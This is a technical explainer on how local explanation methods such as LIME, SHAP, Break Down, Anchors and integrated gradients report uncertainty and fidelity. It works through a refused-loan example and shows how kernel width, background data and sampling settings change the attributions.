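# How local explanation methods report their own uncertainty, and what that means for trust

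## What can be uncertain about an explanation?

A machine-learning model learns from data how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as the probability that the borrower will default. The most accurate models often have too many parameters, thousands or more, for anyone to follow how they work. Such models are called black boxes, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods that describe their behaviour in terms a person can understand. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 conference papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. Most of the methods explained single predictions, and the most common form of explanation was a score for each input feature.

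A local explainer is a method that explains a model's output for one input rather than the model as a whole. Its explanation comes from a second calculation, usually an approximate one, which can go wrong even where the model is right. Some local explainers therefore report a number for how far a reader can rely on them. These numbers measure different things, but researchers use the same few words (certainty, confidence, coverage) for several of them.

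### One refused loan, four explanations

Suppose a bank's model uses three features of a loan applicant: a credit score of 640, a requested loan of 18,000 dollars and one year in the current job. The model outputs a 0.70 probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50.

All four explainers feed the model perturbations, which are altered copies of the input, and measure how the output changes. In the simplest version, some features keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from a set of reference cases, called the background data. With none of the applicant's values kept, the average output is 0.20. Keeping only the credit score raises it to 0.40, and keeping only the loan amount raises it to 0.30. Keeping both gives 0.65, which is 0.15 more than the two separate rises would produce. The extra 0.15 comes from an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature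 depends on the value of another. Here, a large loan raises the output more when the credit score is low. The short time in the job adds 0.05 regardless of which other values are kept, which brings the total to 0.70.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It fits a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model, to the black box's outputs near one input. The surrogate is the solution of

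$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the application, $f$ the black box, $G$ a family of simple models, $g$ a candidate from that family and $\xi(x)$ the one chosen. Each perturbation has two forms: $z$ is the full altered application that goes into $f$, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which features kept their values. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ falls as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice through a cap on the number of features. Apart from that cap, the method is weighted least squares. It picks the linear model with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, where errors on perturbations close to the original application count most.

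For the refused loan, we use each of the eight combinations of kept and replaced features once, and choose the width so that each replaced feature halves a perturbation's weight. The best linear surrogate then starts from 0.133 and adds 0.30 for the credit score, 0.20 for the loan and 0.05 for the job. These signed scores are the attributions. The starting value and attributions add up to 0.683, slightly below the model's 0.70, because a plain sum cannot represent the interaction.

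**Break Down** uses no surrogate. *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) describes how the method starts from the average output, fixes the features one at a time at the applicant's values and records each change. With the credit score first, the changes are +0.20 for the score, +0.25 for the loan and +0.05 for the job, which bring the output to exactly 0.70. With the loan first, the loan gets only +0.10 and the score gets +0.35. Staniak and Biecek choose the order with a greedy rule, one version of which starts with the feature that has the largest effect, in this case the score.

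**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), avoids the choice of order by averaging over all of them. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\Bigl[v\bigl(P_i^R\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(P_i^R\bigr)\Bigr]$$

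$M$ is the number of features, and $R$ runs over their $M!$ possible orderings. $P_i^R$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in ordering $R$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's values. $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee write the same quantity as a sum over sets of features, weighting each set $S$ by $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$, the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, prove that the Shapley value is the average of the Break Down contributions over every ordering. In the loan case, the score comes before the loan in three of the six orderings and after it in the other three, so the score's attribution is the mean of 0.20 and 0.35.

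| Explainer | Low credit score | Large loan | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Break Down, score first | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Break Down, loan first | +0.35 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| SHAP | +0.275 | +0.175 | +0.05 |

The SHAP attributions and the average output of 0.20 add up to exactly 0.70. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME does not guarantee it. Twenty features have more than two quintillion orderings, so in practice the software estimates the average over them from a sample. One such estimator, KernelSHAP, runs a regression like LIME's, but with no complexity penalty and with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the solution is the Shapley value.

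All four rows are calculated correctly, but each measures something different about the same model. The differences are mild here, but in other cases even the sign of an attribution can differ. Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the passenger list of the Titanic and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class would survive. LIME gave his age a score of −0.16, and SHAP gave it +0.41.

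**Anchors** (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) returns a rule instead of scores. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions, true of the case at hand, under which the prediction almost always stays the same whatever happens to the other features. For the refused applicant, the rule might be that if the credit score is at most 649 and the loan is at least 15,000 dollars, the model predicts default. Anchor precision is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule for which the prediction stays the same, say 0.96. Rule coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies, say 0.08. The method searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. In their own lending example, which used data from the Lending Club website, a credit score of 649 or less was enough by itself to fix the prediction "bad loan".

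### Five things people call certainty

The bank could attach several statements of doubt to its refusal, and a reader could easily take one for another.

| What is in doubt | In the loan case | What more samples do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predicted probability | A 0.70 chance of default | Nothing |
| The surrogate's fit | 0.683 where the model gives 0.70 | Measure the gap more exactly |
| The reach of a rule | It applies to 8 per cent of cases | Measure the share more exactly |
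| Sampling error | LIME's 0.30 comes out as 0.27 in one run and 0.34 in the next | Shrink it towards zero |
| Which model to train | An equally accurate model might rely mostly on the job | Nothing |

The predicted probability describes the borrower, not the quality of the explanation. An explainer can describe a prediction of 0.70 faithfully and one of 0.99 badly. The probability itself can also be uncertain. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* illustrates this with two patients. A model gives each a 4 per cent chance of cancer, but its training data may include many people like the first and hardly any like the second.

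The surrogate's fit, or local fidelity, is how closely its outputs match the model's on the perturbations. The worked example used every possible combination, so more sampling could not have closed the gap between 0.683 and 0.70. The gap is wider further from the applicant. When both the score and the loan are replaced, the surrogate gives 0.183 and the model gives 0.25. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, prove the general result for linear surrogates. As the number of perturbations goes to infinity, the uncertainty of the attributions goes to zero, and only the linear model's bias remains in the error term. Closing the gap requires a different kind of surrogate, which in the loan case would be one with an extra term for score and loan together. Sometimes the features used in the explanation are themselves inadequate. Ribeiro and colleagues give the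 example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of particular image patches cannot explain.

Fit also depends on which points count as near the case. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested this on artificial data where they knew which features decided the label in each region. For a case in one region, LIME at its default sampling width mostly picked the features that divide the dataset into regions. When they cut the width to a tenth of the default, LIME recovered the three features that mattered locally. Both answers describe the model, but at different scales, and drawing more samples does not help the user choose between them.

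An explanation's reach is how far it applies to other cases. A linear explanation doesn't specify which other cases it covers, so readers may apply it too widely. Ribeiro and colleagues show a LIME explanation of one film review in which the word "not" counts towards a positive verdict. The same word has no such effect in a second review, so a reader who assumed it did would be wrong. A rule, by contrast, includes the conditions under which it applies. More samples make the estimate of its coverage more precise, and a longer search may find a rule that covers more cases, but if the model treats small groups of applicants differently, only narrow rules will hold.

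Sampling error arises because an explainer uses a finite number of random samples, and it is the only item in the table that more computation can remove. Slack and colleagues ran LIME on a defendant from the data for COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The feature importances from 100 perturbations contradicted those from 2,000. The uncertainty ranges at 100 overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, whereas one was at 2,000. In their formula, the variance of an attribution is inversely proportional to the number of perturbations, so halving the width of its range takes about four times as many. A bar chart of Break Down results can look much the same but may instead show the ordering spread, which is how much a feature's contribution varies with the order in which features are added. Drawing more orderings does not remove that spread.

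The last source of uncertainty is the choice of model, which comes before any explanation. Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and a faithful explanation of one then does not apply to the other. The bank could have trained a different model from the one it uses. With enough computing power, it can retrain many times and compare the explanations, but this only measures how much they disagree. Computing exact SHAP values for the model in use would not reduce that disagreement.

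### Two coverages and two intervals

"Coverage" also has an older meaning in statistics. Interval coverage is how often intervals of a stated level contain the value they are meant to contain. Suppose an analyst runs LIME a thousand times on the refused loan, each time with fresh perturbations, and computes a 95 per cent interval for the credit score's attribution in each run. If about 950 of the intervals contain 0.30, the value that unlimited sampling would give, interval coverage is about 95 per cent, which matches the stated level. A rule coverage of 95 per cent would instead mean that a rule applies to nearly everybody. Low interval coverage always means that the error bars are too narrow, but low rule coverage is not a defect when the explanation is for an unusual case.

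A rule's coverage also depends on the population used to measure it. Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage over the distribution from which they draw perturbations, and for tabular data they build that distribution from a validation dataset. The same rule could have a coverage of 0.08 among last year's applicants and 0.20 among this year's.

The intervals are either confidence intervals or credible intervals. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the target value in 95 per cent of repetitions. Strictly, the percentage describes the procedure and not the probability that a particular interval contains the target. A 95 per cent credible interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the target, given the analyst's assumptions. To compute one, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the attribution before any perturbation goes through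 the model, then updates it with the model's outputs and takes a range that holds 95 per cent of the result. Slack and colleagues compute credible intervals for LIME and KernelSHAP. The probability attached to their intervals depends on the prior and on their assumption that the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution. If that assumption fails, a 95 per cent credible interval may contain the target less than 95 per cent of the time, and only a test of interval coverage will show this.

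Both kinds of interval are for the quantity that the explainer itself estimates. With enough perturbations, the intervals around LIME's 0.30 and SHAP's 0.275 become so narrow that each excludes the other method's estimate. Both intervals can still be correct, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

### "Certainty" in the published lists

Certainty appears, with more than one meaning, on the best-known list of properties a good explanation should have. Molnar's chapter takes its list from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's *Perturbation-based explanations of prediction models* (2018), and defines certainty as whether the explanation reflects the certainty of the machine-learning model. By that definition, an explanation of the refused loan has certainty if it reports the 0.70 and how firm that figure is, even if its attributions are mostly noise.

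Nauta and colleagues include "confidence" among their twelve properties of explanations, the Co-12. They use it to cover both the confidence of the black box's prediction and the truthfulness or likelihood of the explanation. They cite Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, among others, for the first facet only. They report that opinion is divided on the second, because people are poor at estimating probabilities and a stated likelihood may not help them. They classify confidence as part of an explanation's presentation, along with its size and format, and correctness as part of its content.

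Both lists include the other uncertainties under other names, but they use "consistency" differently. Molnar uses it for how similar explanations are across models trained on the same task, and treats random sampling as a cause of poor "stability". Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" first for whether identical inputs get identical explanations, so sampling error falls under it. Lundberg and Lee use the word in a third sense, for the mathematical condition that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's attribution must not fall.

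Tests of confidence information are rare. Nauta and colleagues found two in the 361 papers they examined for evaluation methods. Schwab and Karlen compared the uncertainty of their feature scores with how much the output changed when they masked the features, which tests the explanation. Ghalwash and colleagues related their uncertainty thresholds to the model's accuracy, which is closer to a test of the model. The Co-12 list is still in use. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, names correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence among the properties its evaluation covers, but does not name confidence.

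## Which local explainers report how sure they are?

Most local explainers give no measure of their own certainty unless the user asks for one. Anchors is an exception, since it returns a precision and a coverage with every rule. With the others, whether users see a measure depends partly on their role, because a package may compute it internally, return it to the programmer, or show it on the chart that a loan officer reads. LIME, for instance, computes a fit score for every explanation but doesn't show it on the chart.

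The comparison also includes four other methods. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, explains neural networks by tracking how steeply the output changes with each feature. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, by Slack and colleagues, are versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that compute credible intervals. CXPlain, by Schwab and Karlen, trains a second model to estimate each feature's importance.

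| Method and package | What it returns | Certainty measure | Question the measure answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (lime) | Weights for up to ten features | Fit score and surrogate's prediction, both missing from the chart | How well does the surrogate match the model near this case? | Sampling error |
| KernelSHAP (shap) | Attributions | None documented | None | Sampling error, choice of background data |
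| Permutation SHAP (shap) | Attributions | Error estimate, off by default | How much do the attributions vary between random orderings? | Choice of background data |
| TreeSHAP (shap) | Exact attributions | Check that they add up to the output | Did the calculation go wrong? | Choice of background data, choice of model |
| Integrated gradients (Captum) | Attributions | Gap between their sum and the change in output, on request | Did the calculation use enough steps? | Choice of baseline, choice of model |
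| Anchors (Alibi) | A rule | Precision and rule coverage, by default | How often does the prediction hold under the rule, and how many cases does the rule cover? | Whether the perturbations resemble real cases |
| Break Down (DALEX, iBreakDown) | Contributions in one order | Ordering spread, from a separate function | How much does the order matter? | Choice of background data, choice of model |
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP (research code) | Attributions | Credible intervals, by default | How far off could the attributions be because of limited sampling? | Whether a linear surrogate suits the model |
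| CXPlain (cxplain) | Importance scores | Intervals, if the user trains several explainers | How much do the scores differ between those explainers? | Errors that all the explainers share |

### Fit scores and rules

The fitting routine in the Python lime package returns the surrogate's intercept, weights, R² score and prediction for the original input. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the loan case, the surrogate would predict 0.683, which a programmer could compare with the model's 0.70.

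LIME does not normally show the reader either number. Its documentation describes four ways to view an explanation: a list, a map from labels to weights, a bar chart and a web page. All four show the weights, and the web page also shows the model's predicted probabilities, but none shows the R² score. The "verbose" setting prints the surrogate's prediction, but it is off by default. The loan officer therefore sees the three weights beside a 70 per cent chance of default, and could easily mistake the 70 per cent for a measure of how good the explanation is.

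The R version of the package, which the R software archive CRAN describes as a port of the Python original, handles this better. Its feature plot prints the R² above each set of bars, labeled "Explanation Fit". Neither version reports sampling error. The Python package draws 5,000 perturbations for a row of tabular data and 1,000 for an image, but it doesn't estimate how much the weights would change if it drew them again.

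Alibi, an open-source library that implements the Anchors algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues, reports each rule with its precision and coverage. One example in its documentation explains why a model predicts that a person earns no more than 50,000 a year. The rule is that the person has never married and is recorded as a child in the household, with a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.13. The returned object also includes examples where the rule applied but the prediction changed, which help a loan officer see what kind of applicant the rule gets wrong.

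Users still have to check each rule's precision, because Alibi sometimes returns a rule that misses the target, which is 0.95 by default. Alibi sorts continuous features into bins before it searches for a rule, and sometimes no rule built from those bins is precise enough. It then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that missed the target.

Wording can also change how readers interpret the precision. The Alan Turing Institute illustrates Anchors with a rule about credit score and debt that ends "approval = 95% likely". A precision of 95 per cent is not the model's predicted probability for an individual applicant. It may also differ from the approval rate among real applicants who meet the conditions, because the perturbations can include combinations of features that few real people have.

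### SHAP's sampled estimates

Every explainer in the Python shap package returns the same type of object, which can store sampling error but usually doesn't. The SHAP documentation lists optional fields for a standard error and for lower and upper confidence bounds.

Permutation SHAP can report error estimates, but this option is off by default. The method goes through the features in a random order, then in reverse, and averages the changes in output. In the loan case, the credit score comes before the loan in one order and after it in the other, so a single pass through both orders gives the exact SHAP values. According to the SHAP documentation, one pass is exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. With interactions among three or more features, the result depends on which orders the program draws. The older calling interface averages ten passes by default.

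KernelSHAP has no documented error estimate. By default it evaluates 2,048 feature combinations plus two for each feature, so a model with twenty features gets 2,088. According to the SHAP documentation, more samples lower the variance, but the function doesn't return the variance, so the user can't tell whether 2,088 was enough. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the guide to Alibi's version of the method, recommends experimenting with the number of samples until accuracy and running time balance, which requires the user to estimate the sampling error by hand.

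Another default can hide small effects. Since version 0.47, the shap package has limited KernelSHAP to a fixed number of top features, ten unless the user changes it. With twenty features, at least ten attributions come out as zero. Some of those features may still matter a little to the model, but readers can't tell them apart from features the model ignores by looking at the zeros alone.

Users commonly view SHAP values in a waterfall plot, which starts at the average output and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the prediction. The SHAP documentation lists three arguments for the plot: the explanation, the number of features to display and whether to show the figure immediately. With the default settings, there are no error estimates to draw, so every bar looks equally certain.

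The total at the end of the plot can add to that impression. KernelSHAP and permutation SHAP both make the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output, however few samples they use. If a poor estimate makes the credit score's attribution 0.05 too high, the other features' attributions are 0.05 too low in total, and the plot still ends at 0.70.

Software for R shows that none of this is inherent in the method. The *permshap* function computes exact values for models with up to eight features. For larger models, it keeps sampling until the values are precise enough, with a default tolerance of 0.01, and returns standard errors by default. Its companion *kernelshap* also computes exact values for up to eight features, but combines exact calculation with repeated sampling for larger models. If two analysts applied permutation SHAP to the same twenty-feature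 model, only the one using R would get the sampling error by default.

A user of the Python package shap may not know whether its values are estimates. The package's main function has an "auto" setting that, according to the SHAP documentation, is meant to choose the best algorithm for the model and background data. So the same line of code can run an exact algorithm on one model and a sampling algorithm on another.

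### Measures that need another function or package

Break Down in the DALEX package returns the contributions for one order of the variables and doesn't show how another order would change them. A separate function in iBreakDown repeats the calculation over random orders and draws box plots of the results. In the loan case, the box plot would show the credit score's contribution ranging from 0.20 to 0.35, while the default chart shows only a single bar.

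BayesLIME and BayesSHAP provide an interval with each attribution by default, but the standard lime and shap packages don't include either method, so a user has to know about the problem and install the research code. CXPlain is also separate software, and the user has to train a group of explainers on resampled data to get its intervals.

### Why a repeatable explanation can still be uncertain

Both lime and shap let the user fix a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. This makes an explanation repeatable, which may make it seem more certain, but it does not reduce the error. For example, a LIME run that gives the credit score a weight of 0.27 will give 0.27 every time with the same seed, even though unlimited sampling would give 0.30.

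TreeSHAP and integrated gradients are repeatable for a better reason, which is that they don't sample perturbations at random.

**TreeSHAP** works on decision trees and on models that combine many of them. A tree has a limited number of leaves, the end points where it assigns an output. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case gets there, so the algorithm can calculate each leaf's share of the SHAP values without going through every combination of features. The SHAP documentation calls the method "fast and exact", which is true for a given model and way of filling in absent features.

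The choice of background data can still change the attributions substantially. In the loan example, the background cases had a range of credit scores, and SHAP attributed 0.275 to the applicant's credit score and 0.175 to the loan. Suppose the bank keeps the same loans and job histories in the background but uses only people with the applicant's score of 640. Replacing the applicant's score now changes nothing, so its attribution is zero. The average output rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the loan's attribution rises to 0.25, and the job's stays at 0.05. Both explanations add up to 0.70, and TreeSHAP would reproduce either one exactly on every run. They differ because the first compares the applicant with borrowers in general, and the second with borrowers who have the same poor credit.

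TreeSHAP also has two ways to fill in an absent feature. The "interventional" mode takes values from the background data. The "tree-path-dependent" mode needs no background data and uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. The two modes can disagree when features are correlated, as a small invented tree shows.

The tree is trained on 100 applicants and splits first on credit score. It gives the 50 applicants with high scores a default probability of 0.05, whatever their loan size. It splits the 50 with low scores by loan size, giving 0.20 to the 45 with small loans and 0.70 to the 5 with large loans. Of the 50 with high scores, 35 have large loans, so 40 of the 100 applicants have large loans.

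For an applicant with a low score and a large loan, the two modes give different averages when the loan is treated as absent. The path-dependent mode weights the two low-score leaves 45 to 5 and gets 0.25. The interventional mode, with all 100 applicants as background, fills in a large loan 40 per cent of the time and gets 0.40. The other averages used to compute the SHAP values are the same in both modes: 0.15 with both features absent, 0.375 with only the loan known, and 0.70 with both known.

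| TreeSHAP mode | Low credit score | Large loan | Sum with the average of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.2875 | +0.2625 | 0.70 |
| Tree-path-dependent | +0.2125 | +0.3375 | 0.70 |

The main reason is the credit score in one mode and the loan in the other. By default, the package uses the interventional mode if the programmer supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Supplying this optional argument can therefore change which reason the bank gives the applicant first.

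TreeSHAP's built-in check would not reveal the difference, because both rows of the table pass it. The check is meant to catch calculation errors by testing whether the attributions and the average output add up to the model's output. According to the documentation, it currently runs only when the user explains the model's margin, which for many classifiers is the log odds rather than the probability.

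**Integrated gradients** needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, such as a neural network. The user picks a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that plays the part of background data, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$. At each point it measures the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The attribution of feature $i$ is

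$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, it is the feature's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way. The attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$.

Suppose the bank's model were the smooth function $f=0.20+0.20a+0.10b+0.15ab+0.05c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the credit score, the loan and the job, and each goes from 0 for a typical borrower to 1 for the refused applicant. With the typical borrower as the baseline, the average gradient for the score is $0.20+0.15\times 0.5=0.275$. The loan gets 0.175 and the job 0.05, the same as SHAP. If the baseline instead has the applicant's own credit score, $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for that feature, so the score's attribution is zero and the loan's is 0.25. Similarly, in an image with an all-black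 baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero even if the model relies on it.

Integrated gradients has a numerical error because software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. If a program takes ten steps and measures the gradient at the start of each, the score's attribution is 0.2675 instead of 0.275, and the loan's is 0.1675 instead of 0.175. The three attributions then add up to 0.485, 0.015 less than the true rise of 0.50. The error is the same on every run, so rerunning the program doesn't reveal it, but comparing the attributions' total with the change in output does. Captum, a PyTorch library for explaining models, returns this gap if the user requests it. Using more steps shrinks the gap but doesn't help in choosing a baseline.

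Random sampling can also affect an exact method through the background data. Running time for TreeSHAP's interventional mode grows in proportion to the number of background cases, and the documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen ones. A bank that draws 100 past applicants today and a different 100 tomorrow will get slightly different attributions, each exact for its own background. Sometimes the software draws the sample itself. SHAP's *Release notes* for version 0.52.0, from May 2026, list a new log message that appears when the package uses only part of the background data. Python hides this message by default because its level is "INFO".

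Even with the background data fixed, an exact attribution describes only one trained model. If the bank retrains the model, TreeSHAP may return different but equally exact attributions.

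## What does a surrogate's fidelity score measure?

LIME measures local fidelity with a weighted R². The score is 0 when the surrogate predicts no better than a constant and 1 when it matches the model on every perturbation with nonzero weight. It measures only fit, so the surrogate's attributions can be very precise at a score of 0 or arbitrary at a score of 1.

### The weighted R²

For perturbations numbered $k=1,\dots,N$, the score is

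$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k w_k\bigl(f(z_k)-g(z'_k)\bigr)^2}{\sum_k w_k\bigl(f(z_k)-\bar f\bigr)^2},\qquad \bar f=\frac{\sum_k w_k f(z_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

As before, $f$ is the model, $g$ is the surrogate and $w_k=\pi_x(z_k)$ is the weight of a perturbation. The numerator is the weighted squared error that LIME minimises when it fits the surrogate. The denominator is the weighted squared error of a surrogate that outputs the weighted average $\bar f$ for every perturbation.

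If we use all eight combinations in the loan case and halve the weight for each replaced feature, the weighted average squared error is 0.0011. The model's outputs have a weighted variance of 0.0306, so R² is 0.964. The square root of the error is 0.033, so the surrogate's default probability typically differs from the model's by about 3 percentage points.

LIME computes R² on the same perturbations it used to fit the surrogate, with the same weights. The code is visible in `explain_instance_with_data()` in TensorWatch, a Microsoft library that includes a copy of LIME's fitting code. With 5,000 perturbations and ten features, reusing them usually makes little difference. But if the weights fall so fast that only eleven perturbations have much influence, ten slopes and an intercept can fit them almost perfectly whatever the model does.

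### How the kernel width changes the score and the explanation

The proximity kernel is the weight function $\pi_x$, whose width sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from the case. According to the LIME documentation, the software by default centres its perturbations of continuous features on their averages in the data rather than on the case, so only the weights make the surrogate local.

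The default weights are not very local either. The default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and the software uses the square root of the weight formula in the original paper. As a result, a perturbation that shares nothing with the applicant still gets 41 per cent of the weight of the applicant's own data, however many features there are. With three features, each replaced feature multiplies the weight by 0.74.

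Here is the loan explanation at four widths:

| Weight multiplier per replaced feature | Low credit score | Large loan | Short time in job | Surrogate's output for the applicant | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all perturbations count equally) | +0.275 | +0.175 | +0.05 | 0.663 | 0.951 |
| 0.74 (LIME's default) | +0.286 | +0.186 | +0.05 | 0.673 | 0.956 |
| 0.5 | +0.300 | +0.200 | +0.05 | 0.683 | 0.964 |
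| 0.1 | +0.336 | +0.236 | +0.05 | 0.699 | 0.989 |

As the kernel narrows, the fit improves and the attributions move towards 0.35 for the credit score and 0.25 for the loan, which are the drops in output when only that feature changes. The ranking of the features stays the same here, but that isn't guaranteed.

Suppose a different model uses only the size of the loan. For loans of 8,000, 13,000, 18,000, 23,000 and 28,000 dollars, it gives default probabilities of 0.50, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.90. The applicant wants 18,000 dollars, and the surrogate is a straight line fitted to these five points, with more weight on those closer to 18,000.

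| Weight at 5,000 dollars away | Weight at 10,000 dollars away | Slope per extra 5,000 dollars | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | −0.049 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.070 | 0.58 |

With a narrow kernel, a larger loan counts in the applicant's favour, and with a wide one it counts against them. The *LIME* page in the documentation for ELI5, another explanation library, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Someone choosing the kernel with the higher R² would pick the narrow one, but an applicant thinking of halving the loan needs to know about the wider range.

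*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) proposed a way to choose the kernel width automatically. In a first test on a single-feature curve, a wider kernel lowered R² but made the coefficients more stable from run to run. The program therefore asks the user for a target R² and looks for the widest kernel that meets it. The paper then applied the program, with a target R² of 0.9, to a model of mortality risk trained on health records from 14,407 people. In the two cases shown, the program chose different widths, and an extra year of age added 3.56 points of risk for a 65-year-old but 0.79 for a 49-year-old.

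The method relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens. In the five-loan example, R² falls to 0 and then rises again, so two widths can meet a target of 0.5 and give slopes with opposite signs. The target is also a judgement. Visani and colleagues call 0.9 "a reasonable level" but do not derive it.

Very narrow kernels cause a separate problem because LIME fits its surrogate with ridge regression, which penalises large slopes. When the kernel makes the weights tiny, the penalty can outweigh the errors and pull the slopes towards zero. For a surrogate with one feature, LIME's default penalty halves the slope if the feature's weighted sum of squared deviations is 1. The surrogate's R² would then be only 0.75, even if the model were perfectly linear. Visani and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary, since ridge regression is meant for noisy data and the model's outputs contain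 no noise.

Binning matters as well as kernel width. By default, LIME sorts each continuous feature into four bins, and the surrogate only uses whether a perturbation falls in the same bin as the case. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that for this version of LIME, the average coefficients are proportional to the model's own slopes when the model is linear. It also finds that some settings make an important feature's coefficient vanish. If the kernel is too narrow, only perturbations in the same bins as the case keep any weight. These perturbations all have the same surrogate inputs, so the surrogate becomes a constant.

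*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) qualifies part of this result. With LIME's usual way of sampling within bins, the kernel width does not affect the size of the attributions for a linear model, but the number of bins does. In a test with ten features, changing from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero.

For example, suppose the output rises in a straight line with the size of the loan, and five equally common bins have average loans of 4,000, 11,000, 18,000, 25,000 and 32,000 dollars. The applicant is in the middle bin. The average loan across the other four bins is also 18,000 dollars, so being in the middle bin makes no difference to the average output. Loan size therefore gets an attribution of zero, even though the model uses nothing else. R² is also zero, so a user who looked at the score would have a warning.

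There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. *BayLIME* (2020), which presents a Bayesian version of LIME, says the best strategy is to try several settings and see whether the explanations make sense, but acknowledges that this invites bias. A user who expects credit score to matter most may stop at the first width that gives that result. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) also reports that no criterion is widely accepted for real data. In its simulation, narrower kernels recovered the known local pattern more clearly, but a bank does not know the true pattern.

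### Precise attributions from a surrogate that does not fit

Suppose a fraud model uses two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant claims to have a job, and whether payroll records show one. The model outputs 1 if the two features differ and 0 if they match. LIME samples all four combinations equally often and weights them equally.

The average output is 0.5 whether or not the applicant claims a job, because the records disagree half the time in either case. The same is true of the payroll feature. The best linear surrogate therefore has a slope of 0 for both features and always outputs 0.5. This is no more accurate than predicting the mean, so R² is 0.

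The slopes are nevertheless easy to estimate. Each error is 0.5 in size and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of a slope is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5\sqrt N}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

| Perturbations | Standard error of each slope | Approximate 95% interval | R² with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0 |

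With 10,000 perturbations, the user can be confident that the best linear surrogate gives both features attributions of almost zero. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignores them, since they are the only features it uses. Error bars around the attributions would not reveal this problem, so BayesLIME, by Slack and colleagues, has a separate error term for the mismatch between surrogate and model.

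A narrower kernel helps somewhat. For an applicant who claims a job that the records don't show, if each changed feature cuts a perturbation's weight to a tenth, both attributions rise to 0.82 and R² rises to 0.80, because the surrogate now mostly describes what happens when one feature changes. It is still badly wrong when both features change. Adding an interaction term would fit all four combinations exactly and raise R² to 1.

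### A perfect score for arbitrary attributions

The opposite can happen when features move together. Suppose a model gives an application one risk point for a large loan and one for a large monthly repayment. To keep the perturbations realistic, the explainer always changes the two together, so every perturbation has both features or neither, and the model's output is either 2 or 0.

| Slope for large loan | Slope for large repayment | Output with both | Output with neither | R² |
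|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Any two slopes that add up to 2 fit perfectly. The first row attributes the model's output to the loan and the last attributes it to the repayment. The perturbations contain no evidence for choosing between them, and adding more of the same kind would not help.

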